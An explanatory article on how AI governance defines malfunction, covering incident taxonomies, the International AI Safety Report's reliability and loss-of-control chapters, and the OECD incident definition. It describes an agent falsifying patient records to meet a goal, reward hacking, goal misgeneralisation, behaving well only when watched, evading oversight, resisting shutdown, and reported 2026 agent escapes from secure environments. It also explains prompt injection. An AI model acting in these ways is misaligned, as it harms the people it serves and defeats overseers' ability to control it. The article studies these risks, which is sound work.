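# Malfunction as a risk category in international AI governance

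## What counts as a malfunction, and what it is contrasted with

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a malfunction is harm from an AI system that fails or behaves in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. Governments and international bodies usually distinguish malfunction from misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and from the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments, calls these three categories malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks.

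It can be hard to tell which category a case belongs to. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot how much of a heart drug to give, the chatbot answers with ten times the safe dose, and the patient dies. The model may simply have got the number wrong. Someone may have broken into the hospital's computers and altered the chatbot's dosing table in order to cause such a death. Or the hospital may have bought a chatbot whose maker had warned against clinical use, and asked no pharmacist to check its answers. The nurse sees the same answer in each case, but the remedy might be better testing of the model, better computer security, or more care by the hospital in choosing and supervising its tools. More than one explanation can be true, since a hospital can rely unwisely on a model that also errs.

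### Three readings of the word

An engineer would most naturally define a malfunction as a departure from specification, the statement of what a system should do for a given input. A pump that should deliver five millilitres an hour and delivers fifty has malfunctioned, whatever anyone intended. This definition fits machine learning poorly, where a system learns its behaviour from data. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), a paper on assembling software from machine-learning parts, contrasts a program that computes taxes, whose output is either correct or wrong, with an automatic captioning system, for which engineers have no clear specification to judge the output against. Engineers also use specifications to assign blame when a combination of parts goes wrong.

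*Miscomputation in software* (2017) presents the same difficulty as a dialogue about Google Translate. One side argues that a bad translation doesn't violate the specification, because the program ran its learning algorithms as specified. The other replies that this would be true only if the specification had been to run a certain algorithm on text from the Ukrainian internet, which nobody believes. Yet the obvious alternative, "do an accurate translation", is more like a marketing slogan than a specification.

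The dosing chatbot is in the same position. "Give the correct dose" states a goal, but a testable specification would require something like 99 correct answers in 100, and a system could meet that and still give a fatal answer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that even the best-trained models have imperfect accuracy, and that many experts would be as likely to call misclassification and statistical error "features" of machine learning as "bugs". The paper treats this as a possible barrier to accountability. A developer can respond to a complaint about one death by showing that the system's overall error rate was within its specification.

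A looser definition counts any departure from what the designer intended as a malfunction. By this definition, the fatal answer is a malfunction after all, because nobody at the company wanted it. But intentions are vaguer than specifications, and the designer's may differ from the user's.

A still looser reading counts any harm that nobody intended, whatever the system did. The death would then be a malfunction even if the chatbot performed exactly as its maker had described and the hospital was foolish to use it. Although each reading is looser than the last, it does not always cover every case the stricter ones do. The tampered chatbot departs from its designers' intentions, but somebody intended the harm. Some official texts avoid choosing between these readings. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, counts harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system as an incident,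 so the exact limits of malfunction matter less there.

### Whether software can malfunction at all

Some philosophers doubt that a program can malfunction in the way a machine does. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of malfunction. An artefact *dysfunctions* when it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. An artefact *misfunctions* when it can do its job but also has an avoidable, harmful side effect. The paper's examples are a camera that took good pictures but overheated, and an oven that cooked properly but scorched the floor beneath it.

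Whether an unwanted effect counts as a malfunction depends largely on whether it is avoidable. Petrol cars pollute, but people do not call them faulty, because burning petrol always produces exhaust. A car that squeals is faulty, because we know that cars do not have to squeal. These judgements can change with the technology. Floridi and colleagues suggest that once clean cars are widely available at a comparable cost, people may come to see exhaust as a misfunction too.

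The argument about software starts from the fact that dysfunction is comparative. A dysfunctional starter motor is one that works worse than others of its type. Every copy of a program has the same instructions, and instructions do not wear out, so no copy can be worse than the rest unless the hardware under it fails. For example, if a programmer mistakenly writes a program to calculate x + y instead of x × y, every copy will add correctly. The error is in the design, and the designer is responsible for it.

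In a similar real case from 2008, a patch for the online game *EVE Online* included a file with the same name as one that the operating system needs at start-up, and several thousand computers would not start. No copy of the patch was defective compared with the others. Floridi and colleagues allow that a program, taken as a type, can malfunction in one limited sense. It misfunctions if it has a harmful side effect that a comparable program with the same function lacks, or could lack. They doubt that even this is real malfunction, because it can always be traced to a mistake in the design or the specification.

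The argument concerns programs that people write line by line, but much of it also applies to trained models. Copies of a model share the same internal numbers. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies may give different answers, but the odds of a fatal answer are the same for both. A technician therefore cannot fix the hospital's problem by swapping in a fresh copy. Every hospital with that version has the same problem, so the remedy is more like a product recall than a repair.

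Applying the avoidability test to errors as well as side effects makes the definition of a defect depend on what other models can do. As long as every available model sometimes invents a drug dose, the invented dose resembles an unwanted side effect of the technology, like car exhaust. Once a competitor sells a model that does not do this, the same behaviour becomes a defect. Anyone writing a legal standard for AI malfunction has to decide whether to accept a baseline that changes as models improve.

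The argument carries over less well at its last step, which attributes the fault to the designer. One can point to the wrong symbol in the adding program, but no engineer wrote a line that produces the fatal dose, which resulted from training on data. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply that even for ordinary software, the conclusion depends on two false assumptions: that the engineer has complete control over the machine's behaviour, and that a program is a self-contained unit. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably, and many people are involved in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. On their project's website, Understanding Software (2025), they add that there is generally no single, clear answer to the question of who, if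 anyone, could have anticipated a failure.

The reply seems even stronger for trained models, because developers have less control over how these models behave than programmers have over ordinary code. In Floridi and colleagues' view, there is always a designer to hold responsible. If de Haas and Houkes are right, though, some harms don't result from a designer's mistake, and a government that still makes the developer pay has to defend that as a choice about who should bear the loss.

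### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI safety and policy started with a different word, "accident". Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on technical research. The AI researcher David Krueger has since criticized the division between accident and misuse, but he allows that it was probably a useful simplification in that paper for making the point that misuse is not the only risk (Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*; "x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction).

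According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach in the field by early 2019. They describe misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when their motives are malicious, as when someone makes fake videos to disrupt politics. Accident risk is harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", and their typical example is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. Accident risk is close to the second reading of malfunction, a departure from what someone intended.

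They object that the categories of misuse and accident both focus attention on the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system went wrong. Policy then tries to change a malicious person's motives or access, or to make engineers more careful or competent. Some dangers would remain even if both efforts succeeded. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, Europe's railways helped to bring about the First World War even though nobody misused them and they worked as intended, because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

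Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this third kind of danger structural, and their main AI example is nuclear deterrence. A state feels safe from a first strike if it knows enough of its missiles and submarines would survive to hit back. If AI made it possible to track those forces, even a defensive government might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the war that followed need not involve an AI system.

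Structural pressures also affect the people who build AI, so some accidents are partly structural. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think more and better engineers might have helped, but the pressure on them also had to change. Regulators and courts can change such pressures within a country, but no authority can do so between countries.

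Whether the crash counts as a malfunction also depends on how the term is read. The braking system was in the state its engineers had chosen, so it did not depart from their design in that respect. Only the broadest reading, harm that nobody intended, clearly covers the case.

### How researchers sort recorded harms and predicted ones

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) bases its categories on recorded incidents, whereas the accident–misuse–structure scheme came from reflection on what might go wrong. Hoffmann, a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 harms and near misses drawn from journalism. She studied more than 200 incidents closely and derived six mechanisms of harm, three with intent to harm and three without. She then checked them against a random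 sample of 200 incidents.

| Mechanism | Who intends harm | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and usually the user | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | The user only | The user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | State-sponsored hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
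| Attacks on AI systems | The attacker | A cyberattack changes what the system does | An experimental attack that could steer a Tesla into oncoming traffic |
| AI failures | Nobody | The system errs, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output | An Arkansas program that miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of recipients |
| Failures of human oversight | Nobody | People who should check the system do not catch or overrule it | Staff at an English-testing company who upheld thousands of cheating flags from faulty voice software |
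| Integration harm | Nobody | A system that works as intended does damage in its setting | A Starbucks scheduling tool that left staff with erratic hours and incomes |

In this scheme, "malfunction" is just a word in the definition of one mechanism, AI failure. The dosing chatbot case falls into different categories depending on the cause. A plain error by the model is an AI failure. If someone altered the dosing table, the case is an attack, which the scheme classes as intentional. If the hospital was careless, the case falls under human oversight, or under integration harm if the chatbot did only what its maker had promised.

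AI failures were the most common mechanism in the random sample, linked to 89 of the 200 incidents, though one incident can involve several mechanisms. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one for harmful use. The figures reflect what journalists report, and she warns that integration harm in particular may be underrepresented in the database because it is less newsworthy.

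A more awkward limitation concerns intent, which Hoffmann treats as a spectrum from honest surprise to open malice. In many cases between the two, a developer neglected to think about consequences or recklessly disregarded obvious ones. Outsiders can rarely see how a company made its decisions, so she assumes that the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That is reasonable for a researcher, but it means that "unintentional" includes some conduct that a court might call reckless.

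*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a larger project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks from earlier classifications. Its 2025 edition covers 1,612 risks from 65 classifications. Each risk is coded by the entity whose decision or action causes it (a human or an AI system), by intent, and by whether it arises before or after the system's deployment. In that edition, 34% of the risks were intentional and 35% unintentional, while the intent behind the other 31% was unclear in the original document. AI systems caused 41% of the risks and humans 39%, and 62% arose after deployment, against 13% before. By March 2026 the collection had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 classifications (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

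The near-equal shares show that neither bad actors nor faults dominate the literature's account of AI danger. They don't measure how often either kind of harm happens, since a risk enters the database when someone describes it.

Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and their wording does not limit this to human goals. If an AI system does damage as an expected step towards its goal, the damage could therefore be coded as intentional, with AI as the entity. In Hoffmann's scheme, where intent requires a person who meant harm, the same event would be unintentional.

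### Harm from incompetence and harm from competence

That mismatch points to two kinds of malfunction. Some systems do harm because they are not good enough at the task, and others because they are good at something their developers and users did not want.

The chatbot that confuses milligrams with micrograms is incompetent. Failures of this kind, which include false statements, faulty code and misidentified objects, are usually called reliability failures. The other kind can occur even when a system is competent. Suppose the hospital gives an AI system access to patient records and asks it to shorten the waiting list. The system finds that the fastest way is to mark patients as having declined treatment, and it makes these edits flawlessly. The list gets shorter, but people who need operations do not get them.

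The system in this second example is an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools, such as a database or a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Its behaviour is an instance of misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The systems in both examples could run on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and generates text.

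The MIT repository lists the two kinds separately within its domain of AI safety, failures and limitations. In the 2025 edition, "Lack of capability or robustness" accounts for 9% of the risks and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" for 7%. Slattery and colleagues trace such goals partly to *reward hacking*, where a system finds a way to score well in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure, and to *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations.

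The distinction matters to regulators because progress affects the two kinds differently. A better model should make fewer mistakes about doses, but a better agent with the wrong goal can do more damage before anyone notices, and it will still pass tests of skill. The older terms also fit only some cases involving agents. If the written specification asked for a shorter list, the agent met it, so defining malfunction as departure from specification excludes that case. Floridi and colleagues' distinction works better for agents that do the job but cause harm along the way, for instance by breaking into another organisation's computer to get an answer. This fits their definition of a misfunction, whether or not one accepts their doubts about software.

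Most of the harm in Hoffmann's examples comes from incompetence. She finds that harm so far has been only weakly related to a system's capability, and many of her cases involve simple, single-purpose programs. This is good evidence against rules that cover only the most powerful models, but weaker evidence about agents, because a database of past incidents will under-represent systems that companies have only just begun to deploy.

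### Whether "accident" hides negligence

Krueger's objection to the vocabulary is partly moral. He argues that when companies rush to deploy a risky technology, calling the result an accident absolves the people who researched, developed or deployed it, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. "Accident" suggests an unpredictable event, but in his view people failed to take an obvious risk seriously. He also rejects "misuse", because it suggests a villain who wanted the outcome, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He instead expects ordinary selfishness, with people accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural in this sense, and compares it to climate change.

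Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that the connotations are reversed when a company puts a product on the market. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounds as if it excuses people, because it suggests that the whole system was at fault and no particular person or organisation did wrong. He agreed that "accident" implies a lack of blame in contexts other than product deployment.

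Krueger called this a good point and granted that there was a rhetorical case against talk of structure. His remaining worry was that people who hear "accident" may conclude that developers need only be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes, a third researcher in the same discussion, wanted to keep using "accident" for every bad outcome in which an AI system does something its designers never wanted, however reckless they were. Krueger replied that intentions are themselves incomplete specifications, so the line between intended and unintended outcomes is less clear than it looks, and that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Krueger mainly objected to the assumption that accident and misuse together cover every case, and Byrnes agreed that they don't. For example, neither label fits if two countries fight a war with advanced AI on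 both sides and humanity dies in the crossfire.

Shah seems right about usage, at least for products. Krueger seems right about the Uber crash, where treating it as an accident led people to look first at the vision system and only later at the engineers who had switched off the brake. Both can be right because what went wrong and who was at fault are separate questions, and an investigation can address both in turn. Byrnes gave the example of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose reactor partly melted down in 1979. The presidential commission had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame in its report. "Malfunction" is more open to Krueger's objection than "accident" is, because it attributes the fault to the machine before anyone has investigated, and in the Uber crash the machine had detected the victim in time.

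## The International AI Safety Report: from unreliable answers to loss of control

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they warned of substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and of harm that could be "either deliberate or unintentional". These warnings were about the most capable general-purpose models, and the unintended risks covered only AI systems that people cannot control. The declaration mentioned bias and fairness separately, in a passage about AI in areas like housing, jobs and health, and did not discuss models that simply get things wrong.

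The governments also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks. According to the UK government, the International AI Safety Report delivers on that promise. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations (UN) each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries include China but not the United States, although the United States took part at Bletchley and produces most of the leading models.

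The International AI Safety Report describes how AI systems fail, what reduces the failures and which trade-offs policymakers face. It makes no policy recommendations, though its writers have full discretion over the content.

### How the malfunction chapter changed

The report's category of malfunctions was at first broader than the Bletchley wording and has since narrowed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had three sections on malfunctions, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covered much the same topics. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has only two sections.

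| Edition | Summit | Contents of the malfunction chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | Product functionality issues; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | India, February 2026 | Reliability challenges; loss of control |

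The International AI Safety Report dropped bias because it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It also dropped environmental effects, privacy and copyright. In his foreword, Bengio explains that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including a new UN scientific panel on AI. Neither reason implies that bias has been solved. The 2025 edition cited studies in which CV-screening models often favoured white female names over Black female names, and image generators mostly drew adults aged 18 to 40 when no age was specified.

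Bias was an awkward kind of malfunction, because we can only call something a failure if we know what success would look like. The 2025 edition found no universally agreed definition of fairness and no settled way to measure bias. It also described a mathematical result suggesting that a system may be unable to satisfy every fairness criterion at once, though researchers dispute the result's practical importance. Attempts to correct bias can also cause new errors. Google's Gemini produced pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers in the Second World War, possibly because its developers had tried to make its pictures of people more varied.

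Still, a government that used the 2026 chapter as a complete list of AI malfunctions would miss a hiring tool that marks down Black applicants. The chapter now mentions bias only in passing, for example when it lists "inaccurate and biased medical information" as a hallucination.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition from the field of system safety, objected that the report listed risks without discussing how complete the lists were or how they had been chosen. The 2026 edition partly answers this objection by giving a reason for its scope, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The paper also objected that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing, and this objection still applies. For example, an agent may very reliably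 shorten a hospital's waiting list by falsifying records.

### False statements, flawed code and medical advice

Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. A system is therefore unreliable when it departs from what one of them intended, whether or not it meets a written specification. When a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong, it departs from both parties' intentions, since both wanted the right dose. But if a user asks for something the developer has forbidden, a refusal is reliable for the developer and unreliable for the user.

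The best-known failure is hallucination, in which a model states something false or invented. Models have cited nonexistent precedents in legal briefs and told bereaved airline passengers about reduced fares that did not exist. By late 2025, models had become better at recalling facts, but even leading ones still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions.

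Models also make mistakes in arithmetic and in simple reasoning about cause and effect. Some fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as when a change in background lighting leads a system to misclassify an image. AI-generated code often contains bugs, which can create security holes in the programs that use it.

The chapter cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The figure does not measure how many patients were harmed, and one study cannot establish an error rate for medical chatbots in general. But leading models can pass medical exams, so the result is a reason not to treat a pass as proof that a model is safe to consult. Exam questions usually contain the information needed to answer them, while a patient may leave out an important detail.

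Human professionals also make mistakes, but Bengio and colleagues think AI failures raise distinct concerns because they are new, can happen on a large scale and are hard to predict, and because users tend to trust answers that sound confident. Even developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour or rule out a particular failure. This limits what a regulator can ask for, because a developer can report how often a model failed in tests but usually cannot prove that it will never give a certain fatal answer.

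### Why agents make failures harder to catch

A doctor can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an AI agent acts on its own, so people have fewer chances to intervene before an error causes harm. In one documented failure, an agent sent a user's private image to an outside tool, the kind of mistake that people can review only after the image has been shared.

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected its mistakes, it would complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time. Real agents can sometimes recover, but their success rates still fall as tasks get longer. On a set of 170 research and software tasks, the best models of 2025 succeeded about half the time when the task would take a person two and a half hours, and less than a quarter of the time when it would take four hours.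 They reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that a person could do in 20 to 30 minutes.

Groups of agents can fail in further ways. If a lead agent divides a literature review among several others and combines their findings, an error by one of them could spread to the rest. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time, so having a second agent check the first may help less than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues describe evidence of such failures in real use as limited, but they expect the risk to grow as these groups become more common.

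Developers can reduce failures by training a model on deliberately difficult inputs, or by connecting it to a database so that it can look facts up. They can also test an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, before letting it act in the real world. Researchers propose monitoring how agents already in use interact with tools and with one another.

All these methods have limits. Some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, and there are few systematic or standardised tests of how reliable agents are. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of methods ensures the reliability that critical domains require. They don't say how reliable an agent should be before a hospital or a bank may use it, or who should be liable when an agent causes harm.

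Agents can also fail because someone attacks them. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them follows them instead of the user's. Hoffmann's classification treats these attacks as intentional harm. Bengio and colleagues mention them in the reliability section but discuss them mainly under cyberattacks. Both treatments make sense, because the attacker means to cause harm, which police can pursue, but succeeds only if the agent treats the attacker's text as a legitimate instruction, which is a weakness developers can work on.

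### Three conditions for losing control

The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system that ignores a command to stop does not meet this definition if an engineer can simply switch off the computer.

According to the 2025 edition, the likelihood of such an outcome depended mainly on whether AI systems would have the capability to undermine human control and whether they would use it. It discussed a system's surroundings mostly as a factor in how much capability the system would need. Bengio and colleagues have since made the surroundings a third condition. In their account, a loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity.

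The International AI Safety Report discusses several capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control, including an AI system's ability to plan and act independently, deceive people, recognise a test, evade oversight and copy itself to other computers. It defines each by a system's observable behaviour, so none presupposes that AI is conscious. In laboratory experiments, models have shown rudimentary forms of evading oversight, though they usually failed in basic ways or revealed what they were doing. To cause a loss of control, a system would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world, while people tried to stop it. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough.

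A system with such capabilities would use them against people only if it also had a propensity, meaning a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what people intend. Bengio and colleagues regard misalignment as the more common worry, but recognise that a person could also give a system harmful instructions.

The deployment environment has three important features. The first is how critical the surrounding systems are, since an error in a power grid can do more damage than an error in a shop's website. The second is access, such as to the internet or cloud computers. The third is permissions, meaning what the system may do without asking, such as running code or making payments. An agent that can rent cloud computers has many more opportunities to copy itself than a customer service chatbot, however capable the chatbot's underlying model is.

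Governments and companies can change this third condition without solving alignment. A hospital can refuse to let an agent edit patient records, even if nobody knows how to guarantee that the agent's goals are sound. Bengio and colleagues list possible rules on access and permissions among the decisions facing policymakers, but warn that restrictions in critical settings would also sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Competition is another obstacle, because companies that want to deploy quickly may cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this kind of structural pressure.

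### How a system can learn the wrong goal

Developers cannot fully predict which behaviours training will produce. A system can become misaligned through *goal misspecification*, where developers or users give it a goal that is an imperfect substitute for what they want. For example, people often train models by rating their answers, but a rating measures what the rater believes, which may not be true. The 2025 edition describes a study in which people had limited time to judge AI-written summaries. The summaries became more convincing and less accurate, and often included fake quotations that the raters thought were real.

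This study also shows how hard it can be to distinguish unreliability from misalignment. A reader who finds an invented quotation cannot tell from the text alone whether the model lacked the facts or had learned that convincing inventions earn high ratings. Giving the model better knowledge would help only if it had lacked the facts.

Misalignment can also arise through goal misgeneralisation, as when researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, so the agent learned to go to that place rather than to look for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still play the game well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location.

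More worryingly, a system could learn to behave well only when someone is watching. The 2025 edition compares this to a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa only when its owner is at home. At the time, there was little evidence about how likely this was in practice, and little evidence that goal misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

It was also unclear whether these problems would grow or shrink as models improved. People find it harder to judge an AI system's work when the task is complex, and more capable systems are better at finding ways to earn undeserved rewards. But training with human feedback had already made some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers, much less common. AI tools can also help people give better feedback, and wider training data usually reduces errors of generalisation.

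Some researchers are concerned for a more theoretical reason, which is that a system with almost any goal could achieve it more easily if nobody could interfere, and so would have an incentive to avoid oversight. Even a machine whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not fetch coffee afterwards. Some mathematical models support this argument and suggest that most goals a highly capable system could learn would lead it to seek power.

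The 2025 edition notes that some of the key models in this work falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. It also notes that researchers cannot yet directly observe an AI model's "goals" or define them well. The argument is a reason to look for such behaviour, but it does not establish how often real training would produce it.

Bengio and colleagues sometimes use "misaligned" broadly. Their example of misalignment in an existing system is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. They call it misaligned because it produced outputs that no one intended. By that test, every reliability failure would be misalignment, including a chatbot inventing legal precedents. The chapter's two halves are easier to separate if misalignment requires a consistent tendency towards an unwanted goal, which a few threatening messages do not establish.

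### Losing control without a malfunction

A government could lose control of its decisions even if every AI system did what its developer intended. Suppose officials let AI systems allocate public money. The decisions might be too fast or complex for anyone to check, or the officials might come to trust the systems so much that they stop checking. The 2025 edition calls this *passive* loss of control. It cites many cases of people complacently accepting automated recommendations and warns that competition could push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

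In *active* loss of control, by contrast, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. The 2025 edition concentrated on active scenarios and acknowledged that researchers had paid particularly little attention to passive ones. The 2026 edition excludes passive loss of control from its malfunction chapter and partly covers similar scenarios in the systemic risks chapter, under risks to human autonomy. The move is reasonable, since a system that people trust too much may not have malfunctioned, but it means that the chapter titled "Loss of control" covers only part of that subject.

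Active loss of control is not necessarily a malfunction either, because somebody might cause it on purpose. A person could tell a sufficiently capable system to resist interference and ignore any later requests, including their own. If the system then refused to shut down, it would be following its instructions.

Such a person might want to cause harm, which would make the event misuse. Other motives are harder to classify. The 2025 edition mentions a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Bengio and colleagues add that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems might try to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons. These people would not intend harm, so their actions would not count as misuse. But the system would have done what its user asked, so "malfunction" would not fit well either.

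Better alignment with users would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because such a person would need an obedient system. The relevant safeguards would limit who can give a very capable system this kind of instruction and which instructions the system will follow. The 2025 edition found little work on such safeguards and limited evidence about how many people would be motivated to use AI in this way.

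### Why experts disagree about the danger

Alan Turing and other founders of computing worried about losing control of machines. Experts today disagree about whether this concern is realistic. Some believe a loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction. Others consider catastrophe implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disagreement concerns all three conditions: how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

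Researchers also disagree about what would follow a loss of control. The 2025 edition notes that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without making the internet collapse. An uncontrolled AI system might likewise be a lasting nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Viruses do not plan, though, so the comparison is less reassuring for a system that can respond to attempts to remove it. As of that edition, researchers who fear catastrophe had described only in broad outline how a loss of control would lead to one.

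The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting difficulty an *evidence dilemma* in both editions. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for proof, they may not have enough time to prepare. The dilemma is less severe for reliability, where errors are already common enough to be counted and companies can learn from them. For loss of control in the report's strict sense, conclusive evidence might be an event that nobody could reverse.

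### What later events have overtaken

The 2026 edition drew on evidence published before December 2025, and some of its conclusions about agents were soon out of date. Bengio and his fellow writers had expected this problem and had published two shorter Key Updates between the annual editions, the *First key update* (2025) in October and the *Second key update* (2025) in November. When the October update came out, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report.

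In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. By July, a UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs estimated that task complexity was doubling every four to seven months, according to *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* in The Straits Times. If the four-month rate is right, an agent that could handle half-hour tasks at the end of 2025 would handle two-hour tasks eight months later, and the February figures would have been out of date by the summer.

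The February edition also reported that the abilities relevant to loss of control had appeared in rudimentary forms in laboratories, but not consistently in real use. By August, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broken into companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The agents were running in their developers' own environments and were not in customers' hands, but the companies they broke into were real. *AI Round-Up* (2026), from the law firm Fladgate, adds that Google and Meta have also confirmed containment failures. It describes an incident on 20 September in which an automatic off-switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

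None of this amounts to loss of control under the 2026 edition's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The engineers stopped the model in September after a two-hour delay. These events therefore do not disprove the edition's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control, but its description of how far agents had progressed towards those capabilities is out of date.

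The report does not appear to have had a Key Update since February. The nearest thing to one is a statement that Bengio made for the UN panel on 21 September, after OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that three factors had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. These are close to the report's three conditions. The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the report does, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An off-switch that fails for two hours could meet the panel's definition but fall well short of the report's.

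## The OECD definition of an AI incident, and what the records show

The OECD's definition of an AI incident starts from the harm, whereas applying either definition of loss of control requires judging how an AI system behaved. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to a listed kind of harm. Experts and officials took more than 18 months to agree on the wording, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

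### What each clause covers

"Development" covers harm that occurs before anyone uses the system, such as when a company infringes copyright by training a model on someone else's material. "Use" includes use outside the system's intended purpose and misuse, whether intentional or not. Perset and Aranda do not define "malfunction", but this has a limited effect because a harmful event that falls outside a narrow reading of the term will usually count as a result of development or use.

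"Directly or indirectly" means that the AI system need not be the immediate cause of the harm. If a nurse gives a patient the dose that a chatbot recommended and the patient dies from it, the death is an AI incident even though the nurse decided to give the dose.

The listed harms fall into four groups:

- Harm to people's health, including their mental health.
- Disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes elections and the financial system.
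- Violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Perset and Aranda include disinformation and damage to a person's reputation here.
- Harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation.

The list is broad, and the basic definition sets no minimum amount of harm. Severity matters only for the stronger terms. Perset and Aranda also use separate terms for events that could have caused harm but did not.

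| Term | What it requires | Example with the dosing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss | A pharmacist corrects a dose that would have made a patient briefly sick |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | A pharmacist corrects a dose that would have killed the patient |
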